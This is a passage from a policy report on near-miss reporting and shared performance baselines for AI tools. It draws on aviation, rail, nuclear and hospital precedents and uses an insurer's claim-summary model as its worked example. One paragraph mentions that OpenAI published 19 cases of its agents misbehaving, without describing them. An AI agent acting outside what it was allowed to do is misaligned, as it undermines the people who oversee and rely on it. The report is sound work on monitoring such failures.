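In 2007, the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety in the US, began piloting a version of the ASRS called the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). NASA runs both systems. GAO's *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022) found that only 23 of nearly 800 railway companies had joined C3RS. Those 23 employed about 23% of the eligible workers, but none of the seven largest freight railways took part.

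Company participation matters more in rail because railways can suspend or dismiss drivers for breaking company rules. The FAA can waive its own penalties without asking an airline, but protection for a train driver does little unless the employer agrees to it. Each railway that joins signs an agreement with the regulator and usually with the unions. Railways that stayed out told GAO that they had similar internal systems or had concerns about the programme's confidentiality.

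The system excludes injuries, releases of hazardous materials, deliberate violations and anything a manager saw happen. After NASA removes the names, a report goes to a review team, typically made up of managers, workers and the regulator's inspectors. The team looks for the cause and recommends a fix. The ASRS does not have a team like this review each report. But GAO found that railways outside the system heard little about its findings, so they had less reason to join. Wei and Heim note that some participants have left because they thought the system was ineffective.

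After a derailment in early 2023 released toxic gases in Ohio, the largest freight railways promised to join the near-miss reporting programme. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported that none had joined two and a half years later, although BNSF and Norfolk Southern had started trials. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads*, updated in August 2026, has 21 entries, including Norfolk Southern's trial. NASA expected about 4,000 railway reports in 2025. If the programme costs about $3 million a year, as NASA estimates, each report costs about $750.

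The regulator has made it easier for railways to join. Its *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers and Conductors* (2026) bars participating railways from revoking a driver's or conductor's certificate over a close call the worker properly reported. Previously, each railway had to apply for a waiver. The unions wanted the rule to require their signature on every agreement, arguing that workers would otherwise trust the system less. The regulator agreed that unions strengthen trust but declined, partly because some railways have staff without a union.

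Nuclear plants look for smaller problems called *low-level events*, which are weaknesses that could have had an unwanted effect if some barrier had not worked. For example, a worker might find a valve with the wrong label before anyone turns it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published guidance on collecting these events. Plant staff sort them by cause and look for clusters, since 20 wrong labels in a year suggest a problem with the plant's labeling that a single one would not. According to Wei and Heim, the IAEA also runs three international reporting systems, for power plants, research reactors and fuel facilities.

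Of these designs, the nuclear one is best suited to detecting when a tool gets slightly worse, because it is used to find patterns among events that seem trivial individually. It also needs dedicated staff to sort the events, an expense that a nuclear plant can justify more easily than a claims department can.

### How much voluntary reports miss

Hospitals provide the best measurements of under-reporting because researchers can check reports against patients' records. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) draws on a review of 5,375 records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Doctors had identified 498 adverse events in those records, meaning injuries caused by care rather than by the patient's illness. The researchers then looked for the same events in the hospitals' incident reports, complaints and legal claims.

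Staff had reported ten of the 498 adverse events, or 2%. Patients' complaints and claims brought the total to 18, or 3.6%. Staff had filed 353 reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 concerned any of these events. The researchers had to leave out about 12% of all reports and complaints, partly because some were anonymous, but that could hardly explain such a large gap. A 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, likewise found that voluntary reports picked up about 4% of adverse events.

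American hospitals appear to do better, though the measure is broader. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff of the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked whether known cases of harm from 2018 appeared in any of a hospital's reporting or surveillance systems. Of 266 events, 49% were missing, and the inspectors couldn't tell for another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The inspector general's 2012 figure for missing events was 86%, according to TechTarget. Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and even fewer led to improvements.

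In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. AI failures may go unreported for the same reason, since a claims handler who spots a gap in an AI summary and fills it from the file may regard that as ordinary work. This probably also makes near misses harder to collect than harm. They are harder to audit too, because a patient's record may show an injury but rarely shows one that almost happened.

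People report some kinds of incident fairly reliably. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. A bird strike is hard to mistake for anything else, nobody blames the pilot for it, and at least ten other sources supplement the main reporting system. None of this is true of a small AI failure such as a fact missing from a summary.

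### When the number of reports rises

The number of near-miss reports depends partly on how much people report, so it can rise even while safety improves. A hospital might have 1,000 near misses one year, of which staff report 5%, or 50. If there are 800 near misses the next year and staff report 10%, the count rises to 80. Near misses have fallen by a fifth, but a manager who looks only at the count will think they rose by 60%.

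NASA received 107,879 aviation reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. The number was back up to 106,087 in 2023. In AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA interprets the increase as a sign that aviation workers are engaged with safety. The recovery in flying could also have raised the number, as could more airlines forwarding their reports. The FAA advises against using the data to determine trends.

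To find out which it was, someone has to count the events independently of the reports, as the hospital researchers did with patients' records and the insurer does in its monthly check.

Treating the number of reports as a safety score makes underreporting worse. Regulators in England have used incident reports to assess hospitals' safety, which prompted Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, to examine whether reporting rates could serve that purpose. A hospital that expects a poor rating for reporting many incidents can improve its rating by reporting fewer. A software team whose bonus depended on having fewer AI near misses could do the same.

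### Proposals for AI

Wei and Heim identify seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make. These choices help to compare two very different proposals. Shrishak proposes a voluntary system for AI near misses, modelled on aviation's. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose a national framework centred on mandatory reports, along with voluntary reports and reports from the public. Their follow-up work on the mandatory part includes near misses.

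| Design choice | Shrishak | Dixon and Frase |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning, transparency and accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, designers and deployers, to a shared system | Companies, individuals and the public, to an independent outside body |
| Kind of incident | Broad, since the harms of concern include discrimination and manipulation | Any tangible or intangible harm linked to an AI system |
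| How far the risk has gone | Near misses | Harm, with near misses added in the follow-up |
| Compulsion | None, but incentives to report | Required for some incidents, optional for others |
| Identity of the reporter | Confidential | Known to the authority where reporting is mandatory |
| What happens afterwards | Organisations share what they learned | An independent agency investigates significant incidents |

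US health care has a third approach. In 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, recommended that hospitals voluntarily report safety events involving AI, with identifying details removed. Reports could go to patient safety organisations, which already collect confidential reports about other mistakes. Judged by Wei and Heim's list, this approach resembles Shrishak's proposal, but it covers one industry and uses bodies that hospitals already know.

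Dixon and Frase favour mandatory reporting because voluntary reporting in health care left gaps and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. They also point to the railways, where most companies didn't join a voluntary system. Mandates can also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research finding that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state authorities reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%.

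But people can evade a mandate. Some of those laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* finds that hospitals reported to the authorities only five of the 15 sampled events that they had captured and were required to report. A mandate to report near misses would be even harder to enforce, because the only witness to a near miss is often the person who would have to report it.

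Wei and Heim note that mandates usually cover serious harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. That division makes sense for individuals, but a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026 offers a useful compromise for companies. According to *AAR Gives Railway Safety Act the Cold Shoulder*, it would make the largest freight railways and Amtrak take part in C3RS for two years, but their workers would not have to use the system. A law could similarly require large deployers of AI to give their staff a confidential way to report near misses.

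Critics of near-miss reporting also worry about volume. Years ago, when the ASRS was much smaller, its director told InvestigateWest that its budget had not grown since 1997 and that its staff were fully processing only 20% of reports. If 1,000 AI deployers like the insurer each reported 60 omissions a month, they would submit 60,000 reports a month, about six times what the ASRS receives, and nearly all would describe the same fault. One report for each pattern, with a count and a few examples, would be more useful. The ASRS already combines reports about the same event into one record.

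Language models could help sort the reports. One commenter on NASA's 2025 filing suggested using them to summarise reports, while another warned that any automation that couldn't guarantee anonymity would harm safety. A model could group similar reports after an analyst has removed the names, which would save time without requiring reporters to trust the model with their identities.

The conflict between learning and accountability is harder to resolve. A company that might pay a fine for what it reports will report less, or have a lawyer write the report. Wei and Heim find that systems with both aims are rare. But a purely confidential system can protect an organisation that keeps making the same mistake, and it does nothing for the people affected, such as claimants the insurer has underpaid.

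Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two goals, which seems the best available answer. Aviation does this fairly well. The ASRS forgoes punishment in exchange for information, but the FAA can still act on evidence from elsewhere, and accidents go to investigators. The operators of an AI near-miss system could likewise promise not to pass on reports while leaving every other duty in place, including the insurer's duty to pay claims correctly.

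### Protecting the person who reports

A claims handler has little to fear from an AI regulator, but the employer could discipline the handler for breaking a rule by rereading files or for deciding a claim from a bad summary. A waiver of government penalties, the ASRS's main incentive, would therefore do little for the handler. The railway model fits better. The insurer could promise in writing not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake or a workaround, except in cases of fraud or deliberate harm.

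Removing a name may not hide a person in a small department. If only one handler deals with injury claims in Welsh, that handler must have written any report about a missing Welsh medical letter. NASA's analysts remove such clues by hand, and also remove the railway's name from reports in the public C3RS database. An outside body that pooled reports from many insurers could do the same, but an internal system with six users could not.

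Full anonymity, in which even the reporting system's staff don't know who wrote a report, would protect the reporter more. But then staff couldn't call back to ask which model version was in use or how long the file was, and the report is little help without those details. NASA's approach, which keeps the reporter's contact details only until an analyst has finished with them, seems a sensible compromise for AI too.

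Collecting reports where people already complain also helps. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to a government agency. A handler would probably tell the tool's owner or the software supplier before writing to an agency. A reporting system for AI could follow the airlines' example and have deployers forward reports from their own channels.

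### What exists already

California has for years required something close to near-miss reporting for self-driving cars. Companies that test them on public roads must tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles how many *disengagements* they had, meaning occasions when the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. They must also report the miles driven, so unlike ASRS reports, these can be used to calculate a rate.

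The resulting rates are still a poor way to compare companies. One that tests on quiet suburban roads will have fewer disengagements per mile than one that tests in central San Francisco, even with worse software. A company can also lower its rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. And the reports cover test drives, not the service paying passengers use. In 2025 the department proposed replacing the disengagement count with reports on more specific failures, such as vehicles that stop in the road and can't continue. That would help, because whether a car is stranded depends much less on the driver's judgement.

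OpenAI has disclosed more about its own failures than most AI providers. Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Other companies can check whether their own agents do the same things, and a provider can include technical detail that journalists never see. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish and when, and deployers can't add their own. Readers also can't work out how often the agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks they carried out. The cases also involve agents doing something they shouldn't have, which is easier to recognise as an incident than an omission, such as a paragraph missing from a summary.

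National arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses are rare. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, found relatively stable ones in fewer than 30% of 24 countries, or seven at most. "Relatively stable" is a loose standard, and a country could have a well-established system for reporting serious incidents that hardly anyone uses for near misses.

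### What the insurer's handlers might have reported

The insurer had three problems: the rise in omissions, the rereading, and its failure to record why it dropped a tool. A near-miss system had a fair chance of catching the rise in omissions, but only if other deployers took part.

At 1,000 summaries a month, the update increased omissions from 40 to 60. If handlers had reported 2% of them, the share of adverse events that staff reported in the Dutch hospitals, the insurer would have gone from an average of 0.8 reports a month to 1.2, a change too small for anyone to notice. Across 500 similar deployers, though, the monthly total would have risen from 400 reports to 600. An analyst who saw the increase begin in the same week, on the same model version, would have had good reason to alert the provider.

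The total would not have shown how much worse the model had become, since publicity about the fault could also have led more people to report it. An alert needs much less certainty, because it only has to give the provider reason to test both versions of the model. But the form would need fields for the model version and the date, and many handlers don't know which version they are using. The deployer's software could fill in the version.

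The system might have caught the rereading by accident. Aviation's forms let people explain what happened in their own words, and on a similar form a handler might well have written, "I don't trust these any more, so I read the whole file." An analyst who saw that sentence in reports from several insurers would have learned something that the insurers' usage counts didn't show. A form with only tick boxes would have missed it, as would a system that accepted only events in which a claimant nearly lost money.

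No report would have recorded the department's decision to stop using the tool, because that decision is not a near miss. The handlers might even have stopped filing reports before then. By the ninth month they were reading every file anyway, and one more missing doctor's letter would hardly have seemed worth half an hour on a form. An alert in the third or fourth month would have been more useful, because the department still wanted the tool then and could have asked the provider to fix it or restore the old version.

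## Shared performance baselines for the same model

A *shared baseline* is a performance measure that several organisations collect in the same way so they can compare results. If 20 insurers use the same model to summarise claim files, each can check 100 summaries a month, count those with a material omission, and send both numbers to a common pool. The number checked is the *denominator* needed to turn a count of failures into a rate, and near-miss reports usually don't include one.

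A public benchmark differs from a shared baseline because it is a fixed set of test questions that anyone can put to a model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that outside auditors mostly check model services with multiple-choice or short-answer questions, which are a poor guide to long tasks such as summarising. A vendor's dashboard covers a customer's own work, but the vendor chooses what it displays. A league table names and ranks organisations, which gives them a reason to look good. A shared baseline can work without names, since an insurer needs only its own rate, the group's rate and some idea of the spread.

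### What has to match

| What has to match | What could go wrong among the insurers |
|---|---|
| Model version | Half have the update and half don't, so the average understates its effect |
| Settings and instructions | One insurer's prompt asks for earlier claims and the others' don't |
| Route to the model | One buys from the provider and another through a reseller |
| Task and files | One handles broken windows and another handles injuries |
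| Scoring rule | One counts a missing phone number as material |
| Denominator | One checks random summaries and another only those that handlers complained about |
| Period | One reports by calendar month and another by quarter |

Small differences in how insurers count omissions can shift the reported rate by more than the change they want to detect. Suppose an insurer checks 100 summaries, of which handlers opened 50, and finds nine omissions across six summaries. It could accurately report that 6% of summaries had an omission, that there were nine omissions per 100 summaries, or, if handlers had opened all six, that 12% of opened summaries had an omission. Sidhu and colleagues consider the lack of standard monitoring requirements a significant gap in AI incident governance, and that gap would affect a pool like this from the first month.

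Two insurers that pay for the same model may be getting different ones. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues compared the output of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with that of the versions Meta had published. The output of 11 services differed detectably, and some were further from the original than a different model would have been. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes similar tests on unofficial resellers, and the output of some differed statistically from the official model's. Each insurer should therefore record where it buys access as well as the model's name.

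These conditions are strictest for comparing levels between insurers, such as 4% at one and 7% at another. To detect a change, each insurer can be compared with its own past, so a stricter scorer has little effect as long as its strictness stays the same.

Organisations that choose their methods separately can reach different results, as government trials of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, show. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency reported in 2024 that participants estimated savings of up to about an hour a day on tasks such as summarising. The UK's Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that 20,000 civil servants estimated they had saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The UK Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial in the same months and also observed people doing set tasks. Copilot users were slower and less accurate than non-users at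 analysing data in Excel, although participants' diaries had recorded time savings on data analysis. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

These figures don't show which government got more out of Copilot, because the Australian figure covers particular tasks and the 26-minute figure covers a whole day. METR's experiments with programmers also give good reason to distrust both estimates. If the trials had timed the same short list of tasks, their results would have been far more useful, both for comparing the trials and for the next government deciding whether to buy.

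### How many checks it takes

The insurer's omission rate rose from 4% to 6%. To detect a change from p₁ to p₂, the number of checks needed before the change, and again after it, is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the change at 80% if it is real. With the insurer's rates, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,860 checks before the update and 1,860 after it.

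At 100 checks a month, the insurer would need almost 19 months of data on each side of the update. If it compared one month before with one month after, it would have only about a 10% chance of a statistically significant result. Even if it knew its old rate exactly, it would need about 1,100 checks after the update, which would take 11 months, and it dropped the tool after nine. Twenty insurers together make 2,000 checks a month, so they could compare the month before the update with the month after.

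A shared baseline needs far more checks than the error budget that could prompt an after-action review. A false alarm from the baseline would mean wrongly accusing the provider of breaking its model, while one from the error budget leads only to an unnecessary meeting.

The calculation assumes that people choose summaries at random and score them consistently, that one bad summary doesn't make the next more likely, and that the update reaches all 20 insurers at the same time and adds two points everywhere. Permanent differences between insurers matter little as long as the same insurers each contribute the same number of checks in both months. But if ten new insurers with a rate of 10% join 20 whose rate is 4%, the pooled rate rises to 6% even though no tool has changed.

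Rates that move for local reasons do more damage, for example when an insurer gets a batch of bad scans one month and a new checker the next. The table shows the effect if each insurer's underlying rate varies independently around its usual level.

| Typical monthly variation (standard deviation) | Chance that 20 insurers detect the rise | Insurers needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 19 |
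| 1 percentage point | 75% | 23 |
| 2 percentage points | 57% | 35 |

When rates vary this way, adding members helps a pool more than adding checks at each member. If two large insurers each supplied 1,000 checks and their rates varied by two points a month, the pool would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the rise, even though the total is still 2,000 checks.

The insurers also need to know when the update happened. If they instead tested for a change every month at the 5% level, and the tests were independent, they would get at least one false alarm in about 46% of years.

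A *cumulative sum chart* is designed to detect a change that could come at any time, by keeping a running score of the evidence for it. To detect a rise from 4% to 6%, each summary with an omission adds ln(0.06 ÷ 0.04), or about 0.41, and each complete one subtracts about 0.02. The score never falls below zero, and an alarm sounds when it reaches a set limit. With a limit of 5, false alarms would come about once in 41,000 checks, and a real rise would take about 900 checks to detect on average. Those 900 checks would take the pool two weeks and a single insurer nine months. A single insurer could get a quicker warning by setting a lower limit, but it would also get more false alarms.

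### Model effects and site effects

Once the figures are in a pool, the insurers can separate what they have in common from what is local. Insurer i's omission rate in month t can be written as:

rate(i, t) = a(i) + m(t) + s(i, t) + chance

Here a(i) is insurer i's usual rate, m(t) is the effect of the model, which all the insurers share, and s(i, t) is anything that happened only at insurer i that month. The table shows four insurers before an update and what they would see after it under two explanations, leaving out chance.

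| Insurer | Before | After, if the model got worse | After, if only A has a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| B | 7% | 9% | 7% |
| C | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| D | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Median change | | +2 points | None |

Insurer A's figures are the same in both cases, so it needs figures from the other three to tell whether to call the provider or check its own scanner. The median estimates the model effect better than the average here, because A's local problem alone would raise the average by half a point.

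A simultaneous rise is good evidence against the model but not proof. Every insurer could get more injury claims in an icy winter, and those are harder to summarise. Or several insurers may use the same claims software, and its supplier may have changed how it feeds files to the model. The best comparison is with insurers still on the old version. If the rate goes from 4% to 7% at insurers that updated and from 4% to 5% at those that didn't, the winter probably caused one percentage point of the rise and the update caused the other two.

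A rise in the error rate at one site can also come from the model. Suppose an update leaves the omission rate for short files at 2% but raises the rate for long ones from 10% to 18%. An insurer whose files are a quarter long ones goes from 4% to 6%. One with half long files goes from 6% to 10%, and one that handles only broken-window claims, which have short files, stays at 2%. The insurers would need to report short and long files separately to see that the increases have the same cause. They should also compare rates by route, since the serving bugs Anthropic described in 2025 affected some platforms far more than others.

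### How far models share their errors

Pooling is worthwhile only if one organisation can learn about its own failures from another's. Two insurers that use the same model with the same instructions on the same kind of file should be able to. More surprisingly, different models also make many of the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

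Part of this agreement must come from the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people choose them too. But the reason hardly matters to an organisation hoping that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

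Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by up to 20 employers, each of which ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, almost every applicant would get an interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so the figure may overstate shared error, but an applicant whom one model misjudges still has a poor chance of finding an employer whose model judges them correctly.

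None of this research measured omissions in long summaries, where there is no short list of wrong answers to choose from. Still, the findings make it likely that other users of the same model, and perhaps users of competing models, will run into the same faults.

It also exposes a weakness of shared baselines. If the model has always ignored handwritten notes, all 20 insurers miss the same information and each one looks normal next to the rest. Insurers can use the pool to detect that the model has changed, or that one insurer differs, but not that everybody's tool is poor. To detect that, somebody has to measure how often handlers miss facts without AI. A new member could do this before it switches the tool on, and the others could use the result if their files are similar.

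Shared errors also limit how much of the checking an AI can do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are uncorrelated, both accept 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.3, both accept 3.7%. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers this to 2.8%, while keeping it at 0.3 and halving both error rates lowers it to 1.7%.

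Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 15 models from five families to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared error rose slightly. An insurer that wants an AI checker should therefore choose the most accurate one, and not rely on a different brand to make up for poor accuracy.

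Some shared errors can be detected without a human check. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both must have made a mistake. Gorbett and colleagues count these contradictions to get a minimum for shared error. After correcting for a tendency to say yes, they found that contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared error in the models' written answers. They couldn't detect the rest this way because both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. An insurer could ask its checker whether a file contains an earlier claim, and separately whether it contains none, but consistent answers wouldn't prove that the checker was right.

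An AI checker can hide the rise in omissions that the pool is looking for. Suppose it catches 70% of the omissions the old model made, but only a fifth of the extra ones after the update, because it overlooks the same kind of fact as the updated model. The measured rate then rises from 2.8% to 3.2%, while the true rate rises from 4% to 6%. Detecting a change that small takes about 28,500 checks before the update and as many after it. Twenty insurers that together produce 20,000 summaries a month could reach that number in about six weeks if the checker read them all. But if the checker missed every new omission, no number of checks would reveal the rise. People still have to check a random sample to find out how much the AI is missing.

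### Detecting silent changes

Providers don't always announce model changes. Researchers have developed ways to detect them from outside by sending the same requests at different times and comparing the answers. Gao and colleagues' test compares two batches of ordinary text. Each run costs less than $1, and deployers can run the test on their own tasks.

Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one *token*, a word or piece of a word. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them and looks for a shift too large to be noise. It can detect a single step of further training, and would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

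Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. None were in the 19 OpenAI services. Of the 37, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be more stable. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't answer and two said they couldn't share details.

Only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes to a model without them. The method sets the model to give its most likely answer and searches for short inputs on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as most likely, so the answer varies between attempts. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then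 returns the same token every time.

Their method sends five such inputs three times each. If two tokens are perfectly tied, an unchanged model gives the same answer all three times a quarter of the time, but it would do so on all five inputs only about once in 1,000 rounds. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at eight of 53 services. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a model from the French company Mistral to a different model twice the size. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of about $0.52 per service a year.

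Most of these were cheap services offering open models, so the results probably overstate the risk for an insurer that buys a fixed version from a major provider. The methods also detect any change, and most changes may be harmless or helpful. A test that reacts to one step of training will often flag a change when claim summaries are as good as before.

Change detection and pooled checks therefore work best together. The detector dates the change, so the insurers can compare the weeks before and after it once instead of testing every month. The pooled checks show whether the summaries got worse. *You've Changed* (2025), which describes a method based on the statistics of generated text, suggests that developers share the work through community-run "observatories". One observatory could monitor a model for every insurer that uses it, as long as they all access it the same way.

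### The radiology registry

The closest working example of a shared baseline for AI is Assess-AI, which the American College of Radiology, a professional body, launched in November 2024. In its announcement, *Assess-AI Will Help Ensure the Effective Performance of AI Technology* (2024), the College said radiology departments could compare their AI tools with national figures from sites using identical or similar products. By 2026 the registry covered 12 uses, including detecting brain bleeds and blood clots in the lungs, according to the College (2026).

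Each site removes information that identifies the patient, then sends the registry the AI's results, details of the scan and the radiologist's report. A language model reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist found a bleed. The registry then calculates *concordance*, the share of scans on which the AI and the radiologist agreed. The American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025) describes monthly charts, one for each use and algorithm, that show a site's concordance next to the national rate and its 95% confidence interval. Organisations can't see each other's figures. According to the college's *Assess-AI FAQs*, sites can also compare themselves with similar ones, such as other rural hospitals, and fees range from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on size.

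This design can separate site effects from model effects. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital where concordance dips after a scanner's software upgrade. By sorting the results by scanner and software version, staff can trace the dip to the upgrade and raise it with their IT department and the AI's supplier. Because the case is hypothetical, it can't show how often the registry finds real faults. Two of the three authors also work for the College.

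The weak point of concordance is that it treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, accepts the report as a substitute because hospitals can't measure true accuracy continuously. But the radiologist may have seen the AI's result before writing the report. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI misses five of them but makes no other mistakes. If the radiologist catches all five, concordance is 99.5%. If the radiologist trusts the AI and misses three of the five, concordance rises to 99.8% even though three patients go undiagnosed.

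Some evidence suggests that agreement can drift in this way. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) had four staff at each of two NHS trusts review AI results for old chest X-rays, 18 per session, in ten sessions over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other, which Luis and colleagues take as a sign of growing over-reliance. With so few readers, and different kinds of staff at the two sites, the rise could also reflect some readers learning what the tool was good at.

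In the FAMOS system, each hospital processes its own data and shares only totals, which would suit insurers. The system also uses cumulative sum charts that adjust for patients' age and sex, so a run of older patients is less likely to look like a fault in the AI. The insurers' charts could adjust for file length in the same way. The platform kept raw data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late, so they could report on the X-rays and the AI's output at only one of the two sites.

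The insurer could copy the radiologists' shortcut. Handlers already write down the reasons for their decisions, and if those reasons mention a doctor's report that the summary left out, the summary was incomplete. Software could search every claim for such cases at almost no cost. But like a log that handlers keep, this search would find an omission only when someone had opened the file, so the insurer would still need its random monthly check.

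Radiology also has an easier task. Whether a scan shows a bleed is a yes-or-no question, and hospitals broadly agree on what counts as one. Twenty insurers would have to agree on what makes an omission material before their figures could be meaningfully combined.

### Pooled flight data

Airlines have compared themselves with a common norm since 2010. The FAA and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in 2007. It began with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators, according to ASIAS. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the airlines' data without identifying details. The FAA encourages airlines to give the programme summary data from their flight recorders but doesn't require it, according to a federal filing published on omb.report.

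An airline can compare its rates of terrain warnings, alerts about nearby aircraft and unstable approaches to a runway with those of the whole group, as AeroSafety World (2009) described when the programme was new. One reason to join is that many operators don't generate enough data by themselves to understand their risks, according to the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA). The International Air Transport Association runs another pool, which held data from 15 million flights by December 2023, according to IATA (2023).

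Flight data meet most of the conditions for comparison almost automatically. Instruments record each flight in much the same way whether or not anyone thinks something went wrong, and the number of flights is the denominator for calculating rates. Flight data are therefore much better for measuring rates than the reports pilots write for NASA, although the reports are more useful for understanding why something happened.

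The pool has led to changes that no single airline could have made. In 2022, analysis of collision risk near Denver's parallel runways led to a new approach path, offset by three degrees, to reduce alerts about nearby aircraft. The risk came from the layout of the routes, so one airline could not have removed it by retraining its pilots. In 2014, the industry adopted its first safety measures based entirely on the pooled data, without waiting for an accident.

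It is harder to say how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. In autumn 2007, the industry's safety team reported that the rate of fatal accidents had fallen by 83%, but ASIAS only started that autumn, so it can't have caused the fall. An AI pool would also start at a disadvantage, because a language model has no instrument that detects a missing fact.

### Gaming, unlike tasks and the cost of checking

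An insurer could game a shared baseline by checking only easy files or scoring them generously. It has little reason to if nobody publishes names and the figures don't affect anyone's bonus, because it would only mislead itself. Having software pick the summaries at random removes most of the opportunity.

Providers have more to gain. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently, for example by sending them to a better model. A fixed request like the letter "x" is easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues think a provider who tried this would risk leaving inconsistencies elsewhere and causing a worse scandal if someone noticed. Summaries of real claims are much safer, because the provider can't tell which of the insurers' 20,000 monthly requests a person will later check. If the insurers also share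 a set of invented test files, they should keep it private and replace some files regularly.

The objection about unlike tasks applies to any single score for a model. An update can improve legal research but harm claims summaries, and an average of the two would hide both changes. A pool therefore needs members who do roughly the same work, which limits its size. Remaining differences matter less if members report results by type of file, because the pool can then recalculate each insurer's rate for the same mix of short and long files.

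Staff time is the most practical problem. Reading a summary and its file takes 36 minutes, so 100 checks take each insurer 60 hours a month, and 20 insurers spend 1,200 hours between them. That is a lot for a tool that saves each of them at most 400 hours a month, but the insurer was already making these checks and getting almost no statistical power from them. In a pool of 60 insurers, 34 checks each would bring the total above 2,000 and take each department about 20 hours, a third of what it spends now. The pool could also check fewer summaries in quiet months and more when a detector reports a change, provided it keeps enough old results for comparison.

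Joining would add little work for most members. Each month they would send the number of files checked and the number with an omission, separately for short and long files, along with the model version and the route. A claims manager could put that together in a few minutes, but getting the legal department's approval to share it might take much longer.

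## Why organisations withhold failure data and what could change that

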